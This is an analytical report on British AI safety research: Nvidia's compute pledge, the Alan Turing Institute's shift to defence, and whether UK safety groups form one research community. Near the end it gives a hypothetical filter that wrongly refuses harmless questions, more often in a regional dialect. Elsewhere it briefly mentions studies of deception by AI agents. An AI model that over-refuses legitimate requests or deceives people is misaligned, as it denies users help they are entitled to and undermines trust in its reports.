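In October 2026 Nvidia pledged $50 million of computing a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it is for the wider research community. A portion will go to BOLD and SOFAIR, the two new public laboratories, and to Imperial, which will work on safety engineering and robotics, according to the Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026).

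At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $50 million buys 20 million chip-hours, or about 2,300 chips running all year. That is roughly two-fifths of Isambard-AI, and all of it would go to one subject. At $5 per chip-hour, the same sum would buy about 1,140 chips. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia has signed no contracts and has not yet settled the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms. The $250 million is Nvidia's own valuation, so researchers can't yet tell how many chips they will get, or of what kind.

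They also don't know how much time each laboratory will get. Nvidia has not disclosed this, as Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) points out, and Carrillo found that Imperial had not said which projects or departments will benefit.

The pledge doesn't include salaries, and a lack of money for these could limit research more than a lack of computing power. A researcher who used a full Gateway award every three months would use 40,000 chip-hours a year, so it would take 500 such researchers to use 20 million. At the earlier estimate of £110,000 each, they would cost £55 million a year, nearly as much as BOLD and SOFAIR will share over six years. Fewer people could use the time if they ran experiments like O'Brien's, since 20 million chip-hours would train about 1,250 models of that size. The pledge could help most with these experiments, if Nvidia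 allows them and doesn't divide the time into small allocations.

Nvidia will supply the computing through companies that sell access to its chips. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, worries that researchers who work mainly with one supplier's tools "may produce benchmarks that reflect that stack". He advises the government to insist on open publication and connect the work to its own plans for testing AI, according to *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026).

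Using Nvidia's chips is a minor worry, because a model that deceives its users will do so on AMD's chips too, and Isambard-AI already depends on Nvidia. The software matters more, because the planned research will use OpenShell and Sentry, Nvidia's products for running and protecting agents. A safety test designed around OpenShell could concentrate on the attacks that OpenShell blocks. Nvidia also sells more chips if businesses trust agents, and a team that hopes to keep its donated computing time may hesitate to publish a serious flaw in an Nvidia product. A contract would address much of this if it let researchers publish without Nvidia's approval and use the donated time to test rival products, but it needs to be in place before they come to rely on the chips.

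### Finding out what holds research back

UKRI could settle part of the argument by publishing how many safety projects apply for AIRR time, how many it turns down and how many chip-hours AISI uses. If it regularly turns down good projects, there is a real shortage of computing power. If safety teams rarely apply, more chips won't help them much until they have more staff or a suitable route for applying.

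The Gateway lottery offers a better test. When UKRI picks at random among similar applications, the winners and losers should differ only by luck, once an analyst allows for the priority given to new users. UKRI could ask both groups a year later what they had finished. If the losers did just as well with smaller models or borrowed computers, lack of chips was not their main problem. However, the comparison would cover only small projects, and the strongest complaints are about large ones.

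Neither test would show whether results from open models apply to closed ones. To find out, researchers could choose 20 findings about open models in advance and ask companies to repeat the experiments on their best closed models, with AISI checking the results. If 18 findings also held for the closed models, universities could do a great deal with downloaded models and a Gateway award. If only eight did, access to the companies' models would help universities more than another supercomputer would.

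## What the Alan Turing Institute is for

A company can easily refuse a single university that asks it to repeat experiments on a closed model. It would find it harder to refuse a national institute asking on behalf of all universities, and the Turing might seem suited to this role. Since July 2025, however, ministers have pressed it to put defence and security first. People disagree about whether a national institute should do that or bring the whole field together, including ethics and safety.

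Peter Kyle, technology secretary until September 2025, made the demand, and George Williamson, the institute's new chief executive, is carrying out a version of it. The most prominent critic is Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs Parliament's all-party group on AI. He accepts that the Turing should do some defence work, but says in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) that making it almost the only work is "a perversion of what the original mission of the Turing was".

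That mission was very broad. EPSRC contributed £42 million at the start and the five founding universities £5 million each, so the institute belonged partly to the universities. In its strategy, The Alan Turing Institute (2023) said it wanted to "change the world for the better" through research. That aim was also broad, but the strategy named three main challenges: health, the environment, and defence and national security. Because defence is already one of the three, the argument is about how much defence work the Turing should do and what it should give up to do it.

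### Guidance, standards and fake videos

Some of the Turing's most useful safety work was national guidance. In 2019 its ethics researcher David Leslie wrote a guide to AI ethics and safety for the public sector. He defined a safe system as one that is accurate, reliable, secure and robust, and treated safety as one duty alongside fairness and accountability. He also wanted a named person to be responsible for each stage of a project, and records that an outsider could check. For example, a council that used a model to decide which families social workers should visit would have to name the people responsible for the data, the model and the visits.

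A year later the Turing and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published advice on explaining AI decisions. It describes six kinds of explanation. One gives the reasons for a decision, which is the kind Francesca Toni's group at Imperial works on. Another tells people who is responsible and how to ask for a human review, which an organisation can do without understanding its neural network.

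In 2022 the Turing opened the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. Technical standards specify how to test or document a product, and buyers often require products to meet them. Committees write the standards, and large companies can spare staff for the meetings more easily than charities can. The hub helps newcomers find relevant standards and help write new ones. It is hard to tell how much any of this changed what councils or manufacturers did.

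The Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security studies how new technology affects national security. In 2024, Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the centre found 16 cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake videos, pictures or recordings) that had spread widely during the UK general election campaign, and 11 during the European Parliament and French campaigns combined. They saw no sign that these had changed a result, but found that some voters had begun to doubt genuine material and that some fakes had stirred up abuse of candidates.

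The count was a useful check on predictions that fakes would swamp the elections, but it didn't measure persuasion. One convincing recording on the night before a close vote could matter more than 16 clumsy videos, and researchers can't easily see what people send each other privately. After the American election that November, the team again found no measurable effect on the result, but said there was too little data on how fakes affect voters.

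This study would fit either view of the institute. Foreign disinformation is a security problem, but the centre proposed, among other remedies, that the elections and broadcasting regulators get political parties to label AI-generated campaign material. Working out such a rule takes people who understand law and the media as well as people who understand hostile states.

The centre has also worked on assurance. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), a study with Imperial, examines why so few firms sell independent checks of military AI and why so few customers ask for them. Carolyn Ashurst had earlier worked on safe and ethical AI at the Turing, so at least some of that expertise has been applied to defence.

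### The threat to the money

In 2024 EPSRC awarded the Turing £100 million over five years, or £20 million a year. The institute's income in the year to March 2024 was £45 million, most of it from the government, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Without the award, the Turing would have had to shrink drastically.

An independent panel that reviewed the institute's first five years found clear value in the research but thought the way the institute was run was holding it back, as Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported in April. Jean Innes, chief executive since July 2023, was more hopeful. In her foreword to the review, which EPSRC (2024) published, she wrote of "a significant step towards long-term sustainability".

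By the end of that year, 93 staff, about a fifth of the total, had signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in the leadership. Outsiders also criticised the institute. Martin Goodson, a data scientist who had chaired the Royal Statistical Society's AI section, argued in 2023 that the Turing had been largely irrelevant to the development of modern AI. In July 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, said the institute had spread itself across health, the environment and ethics while ignoring defence, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025). The think tank wanted to replace the whole board.

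The word "ignoring" is unfair, because the institute had its own security centre. The complaint that it spread itself too thin is better founded. The Turing had little more than 400 staff and later cut or completed 78 projects. Even if all the staff had been researchers working only on those projects, each project would have had about five people.

Kyle wrote to the institute that same month. He wanted defence and national security at the core of its work, suggested new leadership, and said further government investment would depend on the institute delivering his vision, according to the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*. He also wanted the Turing to depend less on government money from 2026–27, as Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reports. It is hard to do both, because the main customer for British defence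 research is the British government. The Turing could replace EPSRC's money with the Ministry of Defence's, but it would still be government money.

In August staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the leadership of misusing public funds, creating a toxic working environment and failing to deliver the charity's mission, and warned that the institute might collapse if Kyle carried out his threat. Meanwhile, Innes and Douglas Gurr, who chaired the board, had decided to do as Kyle asked. In their reply of 15 August, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), they promised to do more defence work and to continue research on health and the environment where this suited the government's missions and the institute's private funders.

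Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. By then the Commission had opened a compliance case, which is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the Turing had told about 50 staff that they might lose their jobs. Kyle changed jobs in a reshuffle the same month, but the policy remained in place.

The handling of an earlier complaint helps explain why staff went to a regulator. They had sent it anonymously to UKRI, which passed it to the Turing's whistleblowing team because the institute is legally independent. The Turing says an independent investigation found no concerns. In October Gurr told the BBC that the staff's allegations had "no substance" and that a third party had looked into them, but HR Grapevine's *‘No substance’* (2025) notes that nobody had named the investigator. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how reliable the finding is.

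### A single mission, more or less

That same month the Turing launched a new research programme on defence, national security, health and the environment. It asked Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, to review what it could do for defence and intelligence (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*). The projects it kept included computer models of patients' hearts for the NHS and a more accurate way to forecast the weather.

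UKRI's next review went further. Its verdict was more mixed than the headline of UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed unsatisfactory in review* (2026) suggests. The panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. It recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also recommended that the Turing choose its projects more openly, bring back outside scientific advice, give important stakeholders a place on the board and agree with EPSRC how to judge value for money.

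This last recommendation suggests that the Turing and its main funder had no agreed way of measuring value for money, although the panel had just judged it unsatisfactory. The panel was also the second in two years to criticise how the institute was run. That supports another of Clement-Jones's complaints, that the turn to defence could serve as "cover for broader institutional failure". If the trustees can't choose well between health projects, they may not choose well between military ones either.

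Williamson arrived in 2026 from the government unit that builds equipment for the intelligence agencies. He has made national resilience the main aim, a wider idea than Kyle's. Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head*, reports that resilience here ranges from guarding critical systems to spotting state-backed disinformation. Williamson worries most about Britain's reliance on foreign AI. In June 2026 the American government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models, and he thinks Britain needs some AI that it can use without anyone's permission. He accepts that the Turing can't match the big companies' budgets and wants it to build smaller models.

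In October the institute advertised a permanent post leading this work, with a salary of £96,000 to £115,000. The advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, gives safety as one reason for the work. The institute argues that relying on outside models limits how closely Britain can examine frontier systems, and it promises interpretability research and independent evaluation.

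A British model would help with some of this. Researchers would have its weights, and no foreign government could switch it off. But they still couldn't examine the internals of the closed American models that most people use. Open models are a serious alternative, because nobody can switch off a model that a hospital has already downloaded. The Turing would have to show that its own models were more trustworthy or better suited to British needs. The advertised job includes both training new models and adapting existing ones, and adapting is probably the cheaper place to start.

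The same advertisement lists the institute's mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research. These areas hardly form a single mission, although weather forecasting does belong under resilience. The list omits health, which was in the programme a year earlier, and ethics.

### What only a national institute can do

Innes and Gurr said in their reply to Kyle that the Turing should do science that companies and individual universities cannot or would not do, a test both sides could accept.

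Defence does well on this test. A university can't easily give a changing group of students and visitors access to secret data, while a national institute can keep secure rooms and a permanent staff with clearance. The armed forces will buy AI in any case, and someone other than the seller should check whether it works. Patrick Vallance, a science minister, said in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* that he wanted the Turing to move from a broad set of projects to "a more focused model" that built on its existing strengths.

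Guidance and standards also benefit from a national institute. Edinburgh's philosophers can study accountability without the Turing, but a regulator would hardly have asked one philosophy department to help write advice for every organisation in the country. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, told the BBC that with such a narrow focus people may stop seeing the Turing as the national institute for AI. If that happens, the Turing will find it harder to get universities, companies and regulators to attend its meetings, including those about defence.

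Clement-Jones also wants an institute that can give "dispassionate advice". Suppose the Ministry of Defence pays the Turing to build software that suggests targets, and ministers then ask it whether officers can use such software safely. Its managers would be judging their own product for their largest customer. The government paid most of the Turing's bills before 2025, so the institute was never fully independent. But a funder that threatens to withdraw its money unless the work changes has given staff a clear reason to be careful about what they say. UKRI's panel wants to bring back outside scientific advice, which would help, provided the advisers can publish their disagreements.

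A sensible compromise would be to drop the ethics projects that a university could do equally well and keep the guidance and standards. The guidance and standards require only a small team, and the Turing's defence customers need them too.

### The ethics staff, and who brings people together now

The Turing has shown little sign of choosing this compromise. In September 2024 its plans still included a public conversation in which "everyone can debate the benefits and risks" of AI. A year later, after Innes resigned, managers allegedly told staff that digital society and policy did not interest ministers. The Guardian reported that the projects due to close included work on online safety, housing and health inequality.

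The Turing doesn't appear to have published a breakdown by subject of the 78 projects or of the staff who left, so it is unclear how much safety and ethics work ended. Parliament's records of past witnesses from the institute include a director of ethics and responsible innovation research and several ethics fellows, so Parliament has lost a source of advice if those posts have gone.

AISI now has more money than the Turing. The extra £120 million it received in October is more than the Turing's core grant for five years. The same budget allocated £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News, so even within security the Turing is one of several public bodies. AISI's grants also bring researchers together, but mainly those working on advanced models and serious security risks. AISI does not cover bias, and its staff are civil servants, who can't easily criticise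 a minister's plans in public.

AISI is the better place for research on losing control of AI. Williamson told the Guardian that he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry give for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He has a point about the numbers, which are mostly personal judgements. But weak evidence for a figure isn't evidence that the danger is small, and a country would do well to have at least one public body that takes the question seriously.

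Responsible AI UK and BRAID have taken on much of the rest, but both are temporary programmes. A standard can take years to write and needs revising afterwards, which is a good reason to give the work to a permanent institution.

### How to tell whether the change worked

UKRI asked the Turing for a plan and "critical success factors" by September 2026, and promised an independent assessment of them. Neither appears to be public. The review that Times Higher Education reported in November found the institute on the right trajectory, a better verdict than April's, but outsiders can't check what it measured.

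Parts of the new mission would be fairly easy to test. Suppose a group of hospitals uses an American model to draft 1,000 documents a day, of which 100 are urgent. The group could switch to the Turing's model for one day. If staff could use 95 of the urgent drafts, Britain would have a working backup, even if most of the other 900 documents needed rewriting. If they could use only 50, Britain would own a model but not be much more resilient. The hospitals should also try a free open model for a day. If it did equally well, the money spent on a British one would be hard to justify.

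Secret work is harder to judge from outside, but the Turing could at least publish how many of its tools the armed forces and the operators of power and water systems still use two years after delivery. If most had gone out of use, the institute would have gained very little from giving up its other work.

The harm from the change will show up in the work the Turing stops doing. Leslie's guide came out three years before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover officials who ask a chatbot to draft a decision. The country will have lost little if another body takes over the guide and keeps it current. But if councils are still looking up advice from 2019 in 2028, part of the harm from the new focus ministers gave the Turing will have fallen on people who never deal with the armed forces.

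## Whether these groups form one research community

Researchers can form a community without a national institute. In a working community, a logician hears that police forces can't tell which transcripts to trust, a safety engineer spots a flaw in a war game, and a new PhD graduate knows who might hire them. If the groups at Imperial, Edinburgh, King's and elsewhere don't know one another, each has to rediscover what the others have already learned.

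### Three possible answers

Some people connect the groups, which is one reason to think Britain has a single academic safety community. Ewa Luger co-leads BRAID and helps run a doctoral centre with Edinburgh's computer scientists. Pasquale Minervini worked at UCL's DARK Lab before he studied language models at Edinburgh. Engineers from Heriot-Watt and Imperial helped Xiaowei Huang's Liverpool group with its underwater robot. On this view, the differences in vocabulary are no worse than those in medicine, where surgeons and epidemiologists read different journals but belong to one profession.

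Others see several communities, divided by discipline. A proof, an interview with a police officer and a simulated nuclear crisis are very different kinds of evidence, and few people can judge all three. Some of the disagreements are also about more than method, which gives people on opposing sides little reason to apply for a grant together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe two of these in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Some ethics researchers think work on human extinction takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers think calls for justice are too vague to build into a model.

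The third answer is that the real community is a cluster of organisations in London, in which universities are junior members. *Research Assistant*, a 2026 job advertisement from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute as "the world's largest and best-funded team" on the risks of advanced AI. Google DeepMind is also in London, as is the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which has run shared offices for safety charities, start-ups and independent researchers. LASR Labs has offered full-time programmes of about three months, in which small teams write a research paper under a supervisor. A newcomer can therefore train, publish and find a job without joining a university. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) draws on earlier research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues to describe AI safety as a community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary, sources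 and funders.

### Six tests

Anyone can find a few facts to suit each answer, so it helps to decide first what a community would look like.

| Test | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| Shared problems | Groups with different methods study the same questions and use one another's results |
| Joint work | Papers and grants regularly join universities and disciplines |
| Meetings | Most of the groups attend at least one regular meeting about safety |
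| Training | Doctoral students can prepare for this work alongside people who use other methods |
| Jobs | New graduates have a fair chance of a lasting university post |
| Membership | People say they belong to a British academic safety community |

If the groups form a single community, they should meet most of these criteria. If they form several, each might meet the criteria within its own discipline but not across disciplines. If they form a London cluster, organisations outside universities would provide most of the meetings, money and jobs.

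### One problem that they all share

All these groups have to ask whether a person can really check what a machine does. That person might be a clinician, a police officer, a military commander or the judge of a debate between two models.

The groups could use one another's methods more than they seem to. For example, nobody has tested whether the timestamped video summaries that the Northumbria workshop favoured help officers catch mistakes. Researchers could settle this fairly inexpensively by planting errors in the summaries and counting how many the officers find, much as Akbir Khan's experiments at UCL measured how often judges chose the right answer.

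Researchers disagree on whether all this work is AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make the best case for defining the field broadly. Gyevnar is a computer scientist at Edinburgh, and Kasirzadeh is the philosopher who proposed the accumulative route to catastrophe. They searched two large research databases for papers about AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They found more by following references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 results.

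The papers addressed eight kinds of risk. The most common was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, a category that includes arguments about machines taking over. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. They worry that people who doubt predictions of extinction will stay away from the field if it seems to be only about extinction.

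The search partly explains this result. A paper on classifying noisy data will often contain the word "robust", although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh removed papers with no stated safety motive. They also left out most company research and the online forums where much of the debate about advanced AI takes place. They stopped searching on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so the review contains nothing that AISI has funded. A broad range of topics also doesn't show that the people who study them work together. The terms in the papers fell into four clusters: people and society, reinforcement learning, classification, and attacks on neural networks.

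Silva's study of 69,290 papers from ten conferences defines safety much more strictly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. It puts robustness and explanation for narrower systems in a separate class. Under that definition, most of Alessio Lomuscio's proofs and much of Francesca Toni's work on explanations would not count as safety. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and just eight mention race. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so it would have missed harms that appear only in the body of a paper.

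The British groups partly meet this first test. They share an important problem, but each mostly uses its own methods and writes for its own readers.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller provide the most detailed figures on joint papers. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed.

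Roytburg and Miller then looked at the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. The two sides are similar in size, so the figure would be about 50% if people chose co-authors without regard to side. Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher they could connect in five steps from co-author to co-author. They could connect 16.9% of these pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

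The 83.1% probably overstates the split. Just over half of the 4,564 people had a mixed record, but the calculation seems to have no place for them. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. For every 100 links across the divide, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so the overall share is

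(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%.

This matches the published figure without any links to a third group. The researchers must either have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one of the two groups. Either way, the total doesn't show the people most likely to connect the groups.

Some of the similarity is also automatic, because a person's label depends on the papers they wrote and co-authors share at least one paper. Two people who wrote all their papers together will have the same label, whatever their other interests.

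Roytburg and Miller warn that the connection between safety and ethics research depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between researchers in the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so this concentration is mostly a feature of the whole network and would appear between almost any two groups within it.

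There is no separate figure for Britain. The sample of 12 conferences also leaves out the books and journals where philosophers and strategists usually publish, and the specialist conferences of safety engineers. The split between safety and ethics is probably real, but it doesn't show how often Edinburgh's philosophers work with its computer scientists.

The UK AI Security Institute's 20 Systemic Safety grants provide a little British evidence. Its published list of partners shows four projects that joined two or more UK universities: Cambridge with Anglia Ruskin, East Anglia with Sussex, Glasgow with Edinburgh, and Southampton with UCL. No project joined any two of UCL, Edinburgh, Imperial and King's. Some of the other projects had partners elsewhere, including a maritime company and a robotics company that worked with King's.

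The share among these grants is 20% (four out of 20), but even if they were a random sample of British safety projects, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. They were not, because AISI selected them in a competition. A year is also a short time for two universities to agree a contract and finish a study.

Larger programmes have brought more universities together. Edinburgh's node in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme worked with five other universities, and Marion Oswald's project on AI in criminal justice also works with five. Lomuscio has also published with Nicola Paoletti of King's on agents with memory. The groups partly meet the test of joint work, but they collaborate mainly when a funder wants partnerships and pays for enough time.

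### Doctoral centres

The best evidence for a single community is the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT), which King's runs with Imperial. It took its first students in 2019. Its students specialise in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules that a person or a program can check. They also study philosophy, ethics and responsible innovation, and work on a group project with companies, according to STAI CDT's *PhD programme*.

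Its students have gone into most approaches to safety. Benedikt Brueckner works on verification with Lomuscio, Gabriel Freedman on argumentative language models with Toni, and Richard Willis on groups of agents with Yali Du. Mackenzie Jorgensen co-wrote the Northumbria paper on testing police tools. Anna Gausen co-wrote a report on generative AI and national security with the Turing's security centre. These students trained in the same programme and could easily ask one another for help.

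Other universities have set up their own centres. The University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) describes the programme at York's centre as the UK's "first and only" multidisciplinary PhD devoted solely to AI safety, although the King's and Imperial centre had by then been teaching safe AI to students for four years. York may have meant "solely" narrowly, but people who felt part of the same community would probably have mentioned the other centre.

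Edinburgh's centre took its first students in September 2024 and aims to train more than 50 people to design language technology responsibly. It involves the university's law school and art college as well as its computer scientists. The centre starts from the view, set out in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) in Responsible and Trustworthy in-the-world NLP*, that companies and governments have "deployed-on" the public a technology that they should have designed with people's help.

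King's and Imperial have a quite different idea of safety. STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts* defines a safe system as one with some assurance that it behaves correctly. Suppose a council replaces its benefits office with a chatbot that always states the rules correctly. The chatbot could count as safe under this definition, but a student in Edinburgh would want to know whether claimants had any say in losing the office.

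The groups count as one community in how they train students, since a student at any of these centres can work alongside people who use other methods. But each centre defines the subject differently, and the London centre may be the hardest to sustain. It took 20 students in its fifth intake, in October 2023, and has since offered "aligned" places, which give students access to its activities but require funding from elsewhere, according to STAI CDT's *Apply Now*.

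### Meetings, large and small

The closest thing to a national gathering is the UK AI Research Symposium. UKRI, Responsible AI UK, the national AI research hubs and the doctoral centres help to organise it, and the second was due to take place in Edinburgh in November 2026, according to the National Biofilms Innovation Centre's *UK AI Research Symposium (UKAIRS), 24-25 November 2026*. It covers the whole of AI, including health care and engineering, so a verification researcher could easily attend without meeting anyone who studies nuclear strategy.

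Smaller meetings are more clearly about safety. More than 60 people from Britain and abroad attended the STAI CDT's summer school at Imperial in July 2025. That October the centre held a conference in Bath with two other doctoral centres, one in accountable and transparent AI and the other in environmental science. Sessions covered policy, jobs, safety and AI's effect on the environment (STAI CDT, 2025). Caitlin Bentley of King's led a workshop on why people from different disciplines find it hard to work together, and a manager from AISI advised students on careers in AI safety and security.

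Students also organise their own groups. Two at the STAI CDT ran a reading group on AI ethics, and student societies at several British universities run introductory courses on AI safety, often using a syllabus written outside the universities. These courses can attract people from any department, but they tend to introduce students to the worldwide debate about advanced AI rather than to researchers at their own university who work on topics such as safety cases.

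The groups only partly satisfy the test's requirement on meetings. They have plenty of occasions to meet, but no regular safety event clearly attracts engineers, philosophers, computer scientists and strategists alike.

### Where the graduates went

STAI CDT's *Theses* names ten people who have finished doctorates, on subjects that include verification, social media and deception by AI agents. It leaves out at least two other graduates and doesn't record where any of the graduates went. Other pages make it possible to trace five of the centre's students.

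Patrick Henriksen, the first to graduate, joined Lomuscio's company, Safe Intelligence (STAI CDT, 2023). Jorgensen went to the Turing to study human oversight of AI (STAI CDT, 2025) and is now a research fellow at Northumbria. Willis took a research post at King's funded by Du's AISI grant. Avinash Kori stayed at Imperial on a 12-month EPSRC fellowship and planned to apply for academic jobs afterwards (STAI CDT, *Q&A*, 2025).

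Francis Rhys Ward, who wrote the thesis on deception, has had the most varied career. MATS's page on him, *Francis Rhys Ward*, lists AISI, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and the American organisation Redwood Research among his past employers. He is a mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones, and directs research at Arrow, a new non-profit in London. His career fits the third answer well, because he was trained at a university and now mentors researchers outside universities.

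None of the five is known to have a permanent university post. They are a poor sample, since the centre probably writes about the students with the most interesting news, and new graduates in most sciences start on temporary contracts. But university jobs in safety also compete with better-paid jobs elsewhere. King's College London (2025) advertised a research post in technical AI safety, funded by Open Philanthropy, at £45,031 to £58,426 a year. A job-board copy of the UK AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* lists a permanent contract at £115,000. The institute's post may suit someone with more experience, but few people would choose the lower salary and shorter contract unless they strongly wanted to stay in a university. Even senior academics such as Tim Rocktäschel have taken on a second career in a company.

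On this evidence the groups fail the test of jobs. A list of every graduate's destination could change that verdict.

### What people say they belong to

Some students talk about a community. Jack Contro, who studies how to detect deception by AI systems, says in STAI CDT's *Jack Contro* that he chose the centre because its researchers shared his values. Ward named the "strong community" of students and supervisors as the centre's main benefit while he was there. Both comments come from the centre's website, which it also uses to attract applicants.

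Willis was more reserved. In STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), he said the centre had given him friendships, but that his work so far had been "individual". He hoped to collaborate more in his next job.

A researcher can also belong to more than one community. Francis Rhys Ward calls himself an effective altruist and a long-termist on his Future of Life Institute page. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and long-termists give great weight to people who will live in the distant future. Many of the London charities grew out of these movements, but a police researcher at Northumbria may have no connection with them.

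The students partly meet the membership test, because they feel they belong to a group that spans two universities. None of them describes a British academic community that would also include York's engineers or Edinburgh's philosophers.

### The answer that fits best, and how to check it

The second answer fits this evidence best, though the communities overlap. Verification, responsible AI and safety engineering each have their own funders, journals and training, and would carry on if AISI closed. People move between them most often in London, where one doctoral centre has brought together several kinds of researcher.

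The third answer is right about research on controlling advanced AI, because AISI, the companies and the charities have most of the lasting jobs in that area, and university groups depend on them for grants and for access to the best models. It describes other research poorly. For example, researchers who study bias are not junior members of AISI's cluster, because AISI doesn't study bias.

Some closer links between the two fields would be useful. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that combine their concerns, such as whether a model both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests but refuses 2% of harmless questions in standard English and 12% of those in a regional dialect. A security team might report only the 99%, while a fairness team might report only the gap between 2% and 12%. A developer needs all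 three numbers, because relaxing the filter to help dialect speakers could let more dangerous requests through.

A complete merger of these groups would be less useful. Some philosophers question whether a hospital should buy an AI system at all. Their work is valuable partly because they don't share the engineers' assumptions, and they might ask that question less often if engineers reviewed their grants.

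A survey could distinguish between the three answers by asking 300 safety researchers at British universities, 50 from each of the six approaches, to name five people outside their own department whose work they rely on. If the researchers named only one another, and did so regardless of approach, about 17% of the names would come from their own approach. A figure of 40% would suggest a single community with specialisms, and 80% would suggest several communities. If many of the names belonged to people at AISI, companies and charities, and those people rarely named anyone at a university in return, the London cluster would be the better description.

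The survey would need to include people who call their work "responsible AI" or "assurance", because excluding them would make the rest look like a single community. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded author affiliations for the 383 papers they reviewed, so the survey could start with authors at British institutions.

Tracking graduates would be easier still. An Edinburgh doctoral centre in biomedical AI already publishes where its former students went. AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations* lists 42% in industry, 42% in universities, 11% in research organisations and 5% in health care, percentages that would fit a group of only 19 people. The safety centres at King's and Imperial, York and Edinburgh could jointly publish the same figures, along with the share of graduates who had permanent contracts.
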